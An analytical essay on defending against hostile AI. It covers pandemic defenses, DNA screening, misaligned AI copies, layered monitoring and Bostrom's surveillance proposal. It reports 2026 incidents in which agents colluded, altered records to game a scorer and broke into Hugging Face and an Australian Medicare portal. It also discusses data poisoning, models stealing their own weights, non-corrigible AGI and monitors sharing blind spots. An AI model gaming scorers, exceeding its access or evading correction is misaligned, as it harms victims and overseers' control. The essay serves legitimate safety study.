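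The warning time depends on how early the system detects the outbreak. Suppose it raises an alarm when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease, and infections double every three days. Ten more doublings would reach everybody, so defenders would have about a month. In practice the last doublings are slower, because fewer people are left to infect. If cleaner air slowed the doubling time to six days, defenders would have two months. Clean air and early detection are therefore more useful together, as long as somebody acts on the alarm.

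The technology is not yet part of routine defense in most places. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* offers funding for better methods of detecting and characterizing unknown pathogens. The nonprofit hopes the results will help make sequencing a "trusted, and operationally useful component" of pandemic early warning. The RFP links to two existing projects, Britain's mSCAPE and a pilot called Zephyr.

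Buterin's 3-fold reduction requires more than wastewater monitoring, which can show that a pathogen is in a city but not who has it. Each infected person has to find out within hours and then stay away from others. That takes cheap personal tests, a way to update them for a new pathogen, and enough money for people to miss work. Without this 3-fold reduction, Buterin's total reduction falls from 18-fold to 6-fold, which would lower a reproduction number of 15 only to 2.5.

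### Vaccines, immune support and masks

AI can probably help most with designing vaccines and drugs. Bengio and colleagues call this a likely key defense because current safeguards on AI models are limited. They also mention antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Buterin imagines automating the process from discovering a pathogen to adjusting people's immune systems against it.

Vaccine design was already the fast part during Covid. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Most of the time in between went to testing and manufacturing. Superintelligence might shorten both, for instance by predicting side effects well enough to justify smaller trials, but regulators would have to trust the predictions. If the disease reached everyone in two months, even a vaccine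 tested and manufactured several times faster than in 2020 could arrive too late for most people.

Barten and Martin mention a more radical possibility, a vaccine that spreads from person to person. Like the attacker's pathogen, it would have the advantage of copying itself. It would also immunize people who had not agreed to it, and Barten and Martin list its legality and public acceptance among the main uncertainties.

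People could use general immune support in advance, because it would not depend on identifying the pathogen. However, Buterin gives no trial results for his factor of 1.5. That factor matters less than the other two in his calculation, but without it the reproduction number in his best case would be 1.25, and the disease would spread.

Masks and respirators can protect people in some of the places that lamps miss, such as buses and homes. N95 respirators, a common type, filter out at least 95% of test particles, though a poor fit lets air in around the edges. Like clean air, they work against new airborne pathogens. But people have to know they need them. Lerner and colleagues expect widespread noncompliance if governments ask people to wear masks before an outbreak, so masks are a poor defense against a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone notices.

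Respirators are probably most useful for keeping power, water, food and hospitals running after an alarm, which requires stocks for the workers who run these services. With long use, many filters clog and gradually lose the electrical charge that helps them catch particles. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* describes a material that might help, but the result is early.

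### Screening DNA orders

The defenses above limit a pandemic after somebody releases a pathogen, while screening DNA orders is meant to prevent the release. A company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with known dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and refuses or investigates suspicious requests. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a way to keep malicious people from getting material they would need.

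AI makes the comparison harder, because design tools can produce modified versions of known toxins. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators found that screening software missed many of these designs. They then helped develop an update that caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study was done on computers, without making any toxins. It suggests that defenders here, as in software security, have to keep up with new methods of attack.

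Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. Lerner and colleagues also expect affordable benchtop machines that print DNA, so some customers would no longer need to order it. Manufacturers could build checks into the machines. Safeguards on biological AI tools are even rarer. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 tools that found any safeguards in only 3%.

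### Building the defenses in time

Buterin answers the most obvious objection to his measures, that nobody will install them soon, by pointing out that *AI 2027* assumes a world different from today's. He accepts that many of the measures look unrealistic now, but if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

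This is a fair answer to that scenario, where both sides have robots and factories, but it is less convincing for the years before it. An attacker may need only good advice and a laboratory, while the defenders have to refit millions of buildings. The dangerous period could therefore last from when AI can help engineer pathogens until it can rebuild cities, which may be years. Governments can shorten that period by starting construction before they have superintelligence.

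Buterin also names three conditions for success: local authorities that the attacking AI does not control must run physical security, the attacker must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. The second condition links this domain to the previous one, since an attacker that can switch off a city's lamps and falsify its sequencing data has removed much of the city's protection.

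An adversary could also adapt by choosing a more contagious disease, choosing one that spreads by a route that air cleaning doesn't affect, or starting with more infections. At a reproduction number of 15/18, each initial infection leads to five others on average before the chain dies out, so releases in many cities could still kill a great many people. Measures that work against many pathogens leave the attacker fewer alternatives, and using several kinds together leaves fewer still. The remaining gaps are hard to assess because nobody knows what a superintelligence could design.

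### Mirror life and attacks on crops

Buterin says that his argument does not cover mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed components, and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would have all of this reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward creating mirror life, warned in *Science* against creating it. Immune systems recognize many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least a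 decade away, and they asked funders not to support work toward mirror life unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

The response so far has consisted mostly of meetings and recommendations. Scientists and policymakers discussed the risk at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Such agreements can work well while only a few laboratories have the necessary skills, because those laboratories can decide not to proceed. They offer much less protection once AI can supply the skills to someone who never agreed. (The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to enforce the ban.)

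Buterin argues that mirror life could not produce the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*, and that it is easier to see how both sides could defend against it. The first claim is plausible, because bacteria would take time to spread through soil and water. The second is doubtful, because the scientists were concerned that existing countermeasures might not be enough, especially for wild plants and animals, which nobody can vaccinate or move indoors.

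Attacks on crops would also bypass most of the defenses in this section, since lamps, masks and quarantine do not protect a wheat field. Sequencing could still give early warning, and farmers could switch to resistant varieties if breeders had them ready. But a country would need food reserves to last until the next harvest. Hunger would spread more slowly than an airborne disease, which would give AI more time to help.

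### Whom partial defense would deter

Buterin expects even a well-defended world to suffer badly in a biological war with AI. But he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, because it would have a lot to lose.

Suppose an attacker values total victory at 100, failure at 0, and its present position at 60. It gains by attacking only if its chance of total victory is above 60%. Defenses that cut that chance from 95% to 50% would deter it, even though they would fail half the time. Partial defense is therefore much more valuable than its effect on the reproduction number alone would suggest.

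By the same calculation, some attackers would not be deterred. Nielsen's doomsday cultist puts no value on the present, so any chance of success is worth taking. A ruler about to lose power also has little to protect. Some attackers would be satisfied with partial success, such as a terrorist group that wants to kill a million people but doesn't plan to rule the survivors. Others may expect the attack to be mistaken for a natural outbreak. Unless preventive policing stops these attackers first, defenses have to limit the damage directly.

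Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. Lerner and colleagues note that a state developing dangerous pathogens for defensive research could release one by mistake. Clean air and early detection would help as much against an accidental release as against a deliberate attack.

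## Aligned AI against misaligned copies

Buterin expects defenders with good AI to thwart a hostile AI's plans. Many people hold the more general view that aligned systems will outnumber misaligned ones and keep them in check. Whether that would work depends on where misaligned systems come from once somebody knows how to build aligned ones, and on how quickly the aligned systems can find and stop them.

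### Where misaligned copies come from

An alignment method protects only the systems whose developers use it. Skipping it would probably save time. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, and they cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each developer decides alone what is safe enough, the least cautious one determines the risk for everybody. Successful alignment elsewhere could make this worse by making governments and companies complacent.

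In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin suggest using AI to copy the best safety measures to laboratories that lag behind. This would help a developer who lacks skill or staff, but not one who wants a system without restrictions.

Somebody can also take an aligned model and retrain it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), recommends that developers limit how many people can access a model's parameters without anyone else's approval. That makes theft harder, but it doesn't help with open-weight models. Thieves will usually want the model to obey them, but few will have the original developer's skill or testing equipment, so some may end up with a system that obeys nobody. The model could even take part in the theft. The paper gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a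 malicious person to help it get its own parameters out.

A careful developer can still go wrong if the training data is bad. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where anybody can plant something. In 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a few hundred planted documents could give a language model a hidden flaw, and that larger models trained on far more text did not need more of them. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small model misaligned. The 2025 flaw was harmless, since it only made the models produce gibberish, and superintelligent help might make screening much better. But the attacker could have the same help.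 (Poisoning could also make a model secretly loyal to somebody, which matters most for the systems that protect everyone else.)

Some dangerous systems would be aligned with their owners. Barten and Martin expect some owners to want their AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would run the world better, or because they think somebody's AI will take over anyway and prefer it to be theirs. For everyone else the result is much the same as with a misaligned copy, except that the owner will resist attempts to stop it. An owner who has lost control of an AI will usually welcome help, unless they don't believe the AI is dangerous.

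A well-aligned system might not stay aligned. Rendall and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk when the system has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, and they expect AIs that do not put power first to lose influence to those that do. An owner who is losing to a ruthless competitor can loosen the restrictions on their own AI.

### Byrnes's doubts about good AI

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defense. People may not trust the good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary, and it may not have enough resources. Some threats may also leave no time for a defense, so the only protection is to keep anyone from building the bad AGI.

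Even if alignment were solved, operators would still have to decide whether to trust their AI. Suppose an aligned AI reports that a misaligned copy is hiding in the computers of two banks and a hospital, and asks permission to shut those computers down within the hour. If it is right, waiting could be disastrous. If it is mistaken, or is not as well aligned as its operators believe, they will have let it shut down a hospital's computers needlessly. They cannot check the evidence in an hour, so sensible operators will probably ask for more time. The misaligned copy does not need anyone's permission, so the defender can act as quickly only if its operators already know that it is aligned.

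Byrnes doubts that ordinary remedies such as better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society would be enough. That leaves him with drastic options:

- Somebody forcibly prevents everyone from creating AGI, which would take something like a pivotal act.
- Somebody builds a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, so that hesitant humans cannot hold it back, and lets it fight the bad ones.
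- After an AGI has caused a catastrophe, the survivors build an enormous defense system against all AGIs.

He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these. It is hard to build an AGI that is both safe and powerful enough, responsible people will be reluctant to use one aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be a disaster too. The friendly AGI that nobody can correct solves the problem of trust, but it also makes any mistake in its values permanent. The third option depends on the first catastrophe being small enough to survive.

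Byrnes's argument is much stronger for some threats than for others. A defender that only has to repair its own side's software needs very little freedom, because it can work without entering anyone else's computers and its operators can test each repair before installing it. Trusting the defender becomes a serious problem when it has to act quickly on other people's property, or against a system that has not yet done anything wrong. These cases should be less common if defense has the advantage.

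### Defenders who have to obey the law

Trusted AI would still belong to people, companies or governments that have to obey the law. Barten and Martin consider this a major handicap. A hostile AI can manipulate people, hire helpers with stolen money, and spread to every server it hacks. A defender that did the same would be committing crimes, and its owner would be liable. Barten and Martin compare defensive AI to five kinds of organization that already protect people from human attackers.

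| Form of defensive AI | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems against clear attacks | Few legal options beyond the clients' own servers |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers, with wider powers than a company | Only after somebody breaks a law, and only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Act against foreign targets under the law of war | Usually not against its own citizens; other states may see its actions as acts of war |
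| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a conflict to escalate |
| Sovereign | Take over the functions of a state, or closely advise its leader, within the constitution | May need a democratic mandate, which voters might not give it |

These limits would combine if a misaligned copy were running on hacked computers in 20 countries. A security company could remove it from its clients' machines, and one country's police could remove it from machines in that country. An army or a security service could reach the other 19 countries, but some of their governments might treat that as an attack. If any of the 20 governments refused to help, the copy could keep running in that country and spread again from there.

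Barten and Martin add that an AI might take over without breaking any law, for instance by persuading people, and the police would then never have grounds to stop it. A defender may lawfully shut down a dangerous AI if its owner agrees. If the owner refuses, perhaps only the police could act, and only once the AI had broken the law. Barten and Martin think transferring aligned AI to a government, which has more legal freedom than a company, could help.

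Barten and Martin also think these constraints are fairly hard to escape, because the public will object more to an AI breaking the law the more powerful it is. In the extreme case, an AI might have to take over the world before it could act even slightly illegally. This seems too pessimistic, since parliaments have often granted emergency powers within days when they could see the danger. But they wouldn't see a well-hidden copy until late. Broad powers for defensive AI would also be dangerous in themselves, as Barten and Martin acknowledge.

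### Layers and the single domain

A successful defense would bring large benefits. If defenders could reliably stop a superintelligence at the moment it tries to do harm, they would not need to know whether it was misaligned or obeying a dictator. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that such a defense would remove the existential threat even from open-weight models, which solving alignment does not do.

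Barten and Martin think the best hope is to use several imperfect defenses together. They call this the Swiss cheese model, because an attack gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The defenses include alignment tests before release, monitoring afterwards, protection for domains such as biology and software, and AI tools that help officials decide what to do in a crisis.

If three layers of defense each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If the layers have the same blind spots, perhaps because they all run on the same model, up to 10% get through.

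Barten and Martin then state what they call the single domain theorem: if offense can win in even one domain where winning is enough for a takeover, the entire defense fails. Suppose there are six such domains and three independent layers protect each. An attacker who tries once in every domain will fail everywhere 99.4% of the time. If five domains have three layers and the sixth has none, the attacker wins through the sixth. More spending on the other five wouldn't prevent this, so defenders should look for their weakest domain first.

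The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is hard to determine which domains are sufficient for a takeover. A pathogen that killed most people might not be sufficient if the AI still needed people to run its power stations. Some layers of defense also stop an attacker before it reaches any particular domain. If an alignment test detects a misaligned copy in the laboratory, the copy cannot go on to exploit a weakness in biosecurity. An undefended domain is therefore fatal only if the attacker can reach it, and early detection can make that much less likely.

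Barten and Martin illustrate this with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7. It passes every alignment test but secretly aims to gain more control over its network, and it begins hiding copies of itself in neighboring systems. A cybersecurity monitor detects unusual traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the AI is using too much computing power. A crisis center connects the two warnings, and human operators isolate the servers in time.

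The story explains how later layers can make up for a failure in the first, but it assumes that the AI leaves traces and that people act on them promptly. Two incidents in 2026 tested both assumptions with real agents, though ones much weaker than superintelligence.

### Twelve days in July

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult hacking test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Each was supposed to work alone. METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files in the week it studied. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

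Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main part of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20, 12 days after the main part of the attack began, the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

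Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system for sorting security alerts detected it. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. This is good evidence that AI can help a defender keep up with an AI attacker.

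It is also a small example of the handicap that Barten and Martin describe. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. It observed that the attackers had no usage policy to obey. It advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack, but did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. Vetted access for defenders might also solve this problem.

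The 12 days are especially worrying because most of the agents were not trying to hide from people, and a misaligned copy that wanted to avoid human attention might have lasted longer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the findings of METR and Redwood, reports that agents did try to alter records of their actions, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, so there is no independent account of why its monitoring failed.

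Even understanding the attack afterwards required a lot of AI. METR estimated that its investigation, posted on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, used about $400,000 worth of model output, or roughly $300 for each of the approximately 1,300 transcripts OpenAI had provided. METR relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

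This caused at least one problem. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second AI analyst thought the first might have made the behavior sound too serious. METR saw no evidence that either analyst had downplayed the behavior on purpose. But if models tend to excuse models like themselves, monitors built from the same model will miss the same things, and layers of them will protect people much less than layers of independent monitors would.

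### Ninety-two days in Australia

The other incident did less damage but took much longer to come to light. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review that covered "billions" of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine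 days after the email. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected strongly to OpenAI's delay.

The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to tell the prime minister's office. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. The other 38 days passed while people decided whom to tell and read their email, and a more capable defensive AI would not have helped unless somebody had authorized it to raise the alarm.

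Both incidents show that the company with the most information about an AI can be slow to notice what it is doing. They do not show that misaligned AI would win. The agents were pursuing narrow tasks and did not try to take over anything larger. OpenAI had also been running the models behind both attacks without the usual safeguards of its public products, and it has extended its monitoring since July.

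### When greater resources decide the outcome

The main reply to these worries is that aligned systems would have far more resources than a misaligned copy, which would start with whatever it could steal. Companies and governments prefer to buy AI they can trust, so aligned systems should run on most of the world's computing power. Barten and Martin accept that a defensive AI could also have lawful access to money and staff, public credibility, and help from the authorities.

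This advantage should be decisive if the defenders find the copy while it is small. Suppose the copy starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and doubles its own every week while theirs stay constant, so each week of delay halves their lead. If they find it after 12 days, as in July, it has grown about threefold, and they still have about 300 times as much. If they find it after 83 days, which is how long Australia waited for OpenAI's email, it has grown about 3,700-fold and has overtaken them. Real growth would probably slow as the copy ran out of easy targets, and a larger copy would be harder to hide.

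Finding the misaligned copy early is a good use of greater resources. Nobody could afford to examine billions of agent runs at $300 each, but cheap automatic checks could select the few that deserve a closer look. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI as a possibly disloyal insider, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly, and they expect monitoring to improve as AI does.

Barten and Martin also consider having aligned AI fill the useful roles in the economy, so that hostile AI can earn less. But they point out that law-abiding systems cannot fill illegal roles, such as theft, and that a takeover may not require much money.

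Resources matter most in contests that reward quantity, such as searching a large body of software for flaws. They matter much less when, as Tyre describes, an attacker can cheaply develop a weapon that defenders cannot stop. A misaligned copy that needs only one pathogen and a few helpers can attack without having more resources than the defenders, so in biology the defenders' advantage depends on building defenses before an attack.

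The advantage also depends on whether the systems believed to be aligned actually are. If nearly all of them are copies of one model with a hidden flaw, most of the world's computing power could be running misaligned systems at once. Using models from several developers would reduce this danger. It would also create more chances for a mistake, but one flawed model out of five is much easier to contain when the other four monitor it.

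Misaligned systems may also attack before they are ready, which would favor the defenders. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Barten and Martin quote, points out that a model whose developer plans to replace it within months may not be able to wait until it is sure of winning. Early attackers would be relatively weak, and defenders could learn from each failed attack. A copy that no one plans to replace, such as one on a criminal's private servers, has no such reason to hurry.

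If the defenders are too late, only crude options remain. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, releasing specialized AI tools against it, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere to damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse and the shutdown would also disrupt the defenders' own computers and communications, removing most of their advantage over the copy.

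## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance and policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what it would take to stop attackers while they are still preparing, including those whom no punishment would deter. Vermeer's last resorts apply only after a rogue AI has spread, and masks and vaccines limit a pandemic only after somebody has started one. Bostrom's answer is near-total surveillance, backed by an authority that can overrule states. He stops short of recommending this all things considered, but argues that it may be the only general protection if a certain kind of technology exists. He leaves open whether one does.

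### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Inventions can't be undone, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than good policy.

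Nuclear weapons turned out gray because their ingredients are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that they were as easy to make as in Tyre's example, requiring only a battery, some metal and glass. Governments could close physics departments to keep these "easy nukes" secret, but the banned students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Governments could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and police enforce the ban with home raids and on-the-spot executions.

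The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
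2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". Nielsen's doomsday cultist is one of them.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, more than twice the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted a level of harm bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance might accept more of it.

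### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives | A few powerful actors gain by doing something devastating |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm |
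| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter | A hidden risk that nobody intended or expected |

For Type 1, the harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it has to be to devastate civilization. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to build one. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that kills billions, one success is enough, and Bostrom would expect civilization to last only a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

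The danger in Type 2a doesn't depend on fanatics. During the Cold War, both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack (second-strike capability), largely because submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Each side would then have had reason to strike first out of fear, as Herd expects of AI owners. Bostrom also puts some AI races in this category, because a developer may launch an unsafe system to avoid losing its lead to someone more reckless.

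The Type 0 example is far-fetched, but it draws on real events. Before the first nuclear test, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would be inert contributed to the explosion. A developer could make the same kind of error and sincerely believe that a misaligned superintelligence was aligned.

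### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development worldwide would itself be a catastrophe. He is more favorable to slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can gain time, but it does not solve cases where destruction stays easier than protection.

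Changing people's motives does little to reduce the Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many people would have to use a black ball to devastate civilization. For example, if 10,000 people would use one, and the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, then halving the group to 5,000 lowers the chance that there are enough of them from 100% to about 92%. Changing motives matters much more in Type 2a, where it may involve only two governments. The possibility of a safe first strike would be less worrying if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

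That leaves policing and governance. Policing addresses Type 1, because officers can intercept a person who doesn't fear arrest. Governance addresses Type 2, where states have reasons to do harm or to let their citizens do it. Some Type 1 threats need both, since a single country that refused to monitor its population could shelter a group able to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. Stronger policing alone could make Type 2a worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that tightly controlled their people.

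The governance could be a treaty with intrusive inspections, but neither a treaty nor a world government is required. Bostrom writes that one superpower would suffice for this narrow purpose if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. That is close to the pivotal act that Critch opposes.

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and humans supervise the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian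 names to remind readers of the other ways people could use such a system.

If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people, which is less than 1% of world output. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the equipment costs. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

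He also sketches milder versions. Only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. Or the system could send anonymized footage to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities only if at least ten of them found it suspicious.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such a system after a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. A government could build the system in advance and leave it switched off, but he concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

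Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and make everyone else guarded and conventional. He adds that a world government taken over by a bad ideology might never permit an experiment that showed a better way. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" between these dangers and the benefits.

### What superintelligence would change

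Older police states needed enormous numbers of people to watch everyone else. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), an essay on Schneier's blog, argues that AI makes even East Germany's network look archaic, but adds that governments can still choose not to build such systems. In Bostrom's sketch, human officers judge the suspicious cases. Superintelligence could judge them too, and it could trace a plan through months of conversations and purchases that each look innocent. Once it could also build the tags, watching everyone might cost very little.

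Accuracy would still be a problem because plotters are so rare. Bostrom thinks it plausible that nothing deters more than one person in a million within the residual, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each year, it would accuse eight million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each real plotter. If it caught 99.9% of 8,000 plotters, eight would get through. Eight destroyed cities would fall short of Bostrom's threshold, but eight releases of a pathogen that could kill billions would reach it. Superintelligence should make far fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the plotters may have AI that helps them look harmless.

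The panopticon is also poorly suited to catching an AI attacker, because its tags monitor people. Bostrom notes that police would not need to break encryption, because the tags would show them what people type and what is on their screens. But a misaligned copy of an AI running on a hidden server has no keyboard or screen, so the authorities would have to monitor chips and data centers to catch it.

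The most hopeful change is that AI could help surveillance better protect privacy. An officer who watches a video of someone's home sees everything in it, but an AI inspector could report only violations and delete the rest. Ben Garfinkel's *The future of surveillance* (2018) explores ways to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum developed one such method for phone records. Police investigating a series of robberies may want to know which phones were near all the crime scenes. Normally they would collect the number of every phone in each area, but this method compares encrypted lists and reveals only the numbers that appear on all of them.

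### Inspectors that learn only whether someone broke a rule

Steve Omohundro, founder of Beneficial AI Research, has described tools that could extend this approach. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by humans. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro explains how "provable contracts" would enforce such requirements. An AI that wants to act submits the action with a mathematical proof that it satisfies the rules. A small program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is simple even though finding one can take great intelligence, and Omohundro mentions a working checker of 708 lines.

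These contracts can use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Omohundro proposes this technology for controlling AI, but it could also be used to monitor people. For example, a benchtop machine that prints DNA could encrypt a laboratory's designs and print only sequences that come with a proof that they are not on a list of dangerous ones. An inspector would learn that the laboratory had complied without learning what it was working on.

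In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as they are protected today. "Provably" includes strong practical safeguards as well as mathematics. Nielsen thinks provably safe AI works only if good actors build the AI, whereas surveillance can also catch bad actors. Nielsen sees plenty of room for better designs because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and rarely split the work among bodies with different motives. Bostrom similarly suggests a system that runs only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each of them only the information they need.

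None of this works unless someone writes a precise rule, such as "do not print these sequences" rather than "do not prepare a massacre." As with verified software, a valid proof of the wrong property gives no protection. Even the list of sequences would need constant updating, because AI can design variants.

The data also have to be true and complete. Omohundro points to cameras that cryptographically sign their pictures, which shows that nobody has altered them. A signature doesn't rule out a staged scene or a second laboratory without cameras. Omohundro accepts that people with untracked computers could run whatever models they like, and would therefore place the checks where AI acts on the world, such as in drones and on social media sites.

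The proposal also depends on secure hardware. Omohundro writes that AI regulation is impossible without cybersecurity, and that devices are much harder to secure when an adversary physically has them. Each person would have physical possession of the freedom tag that monitors them. The encryption would also have to last, because a weakness like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could expose years of stored recordings at once.

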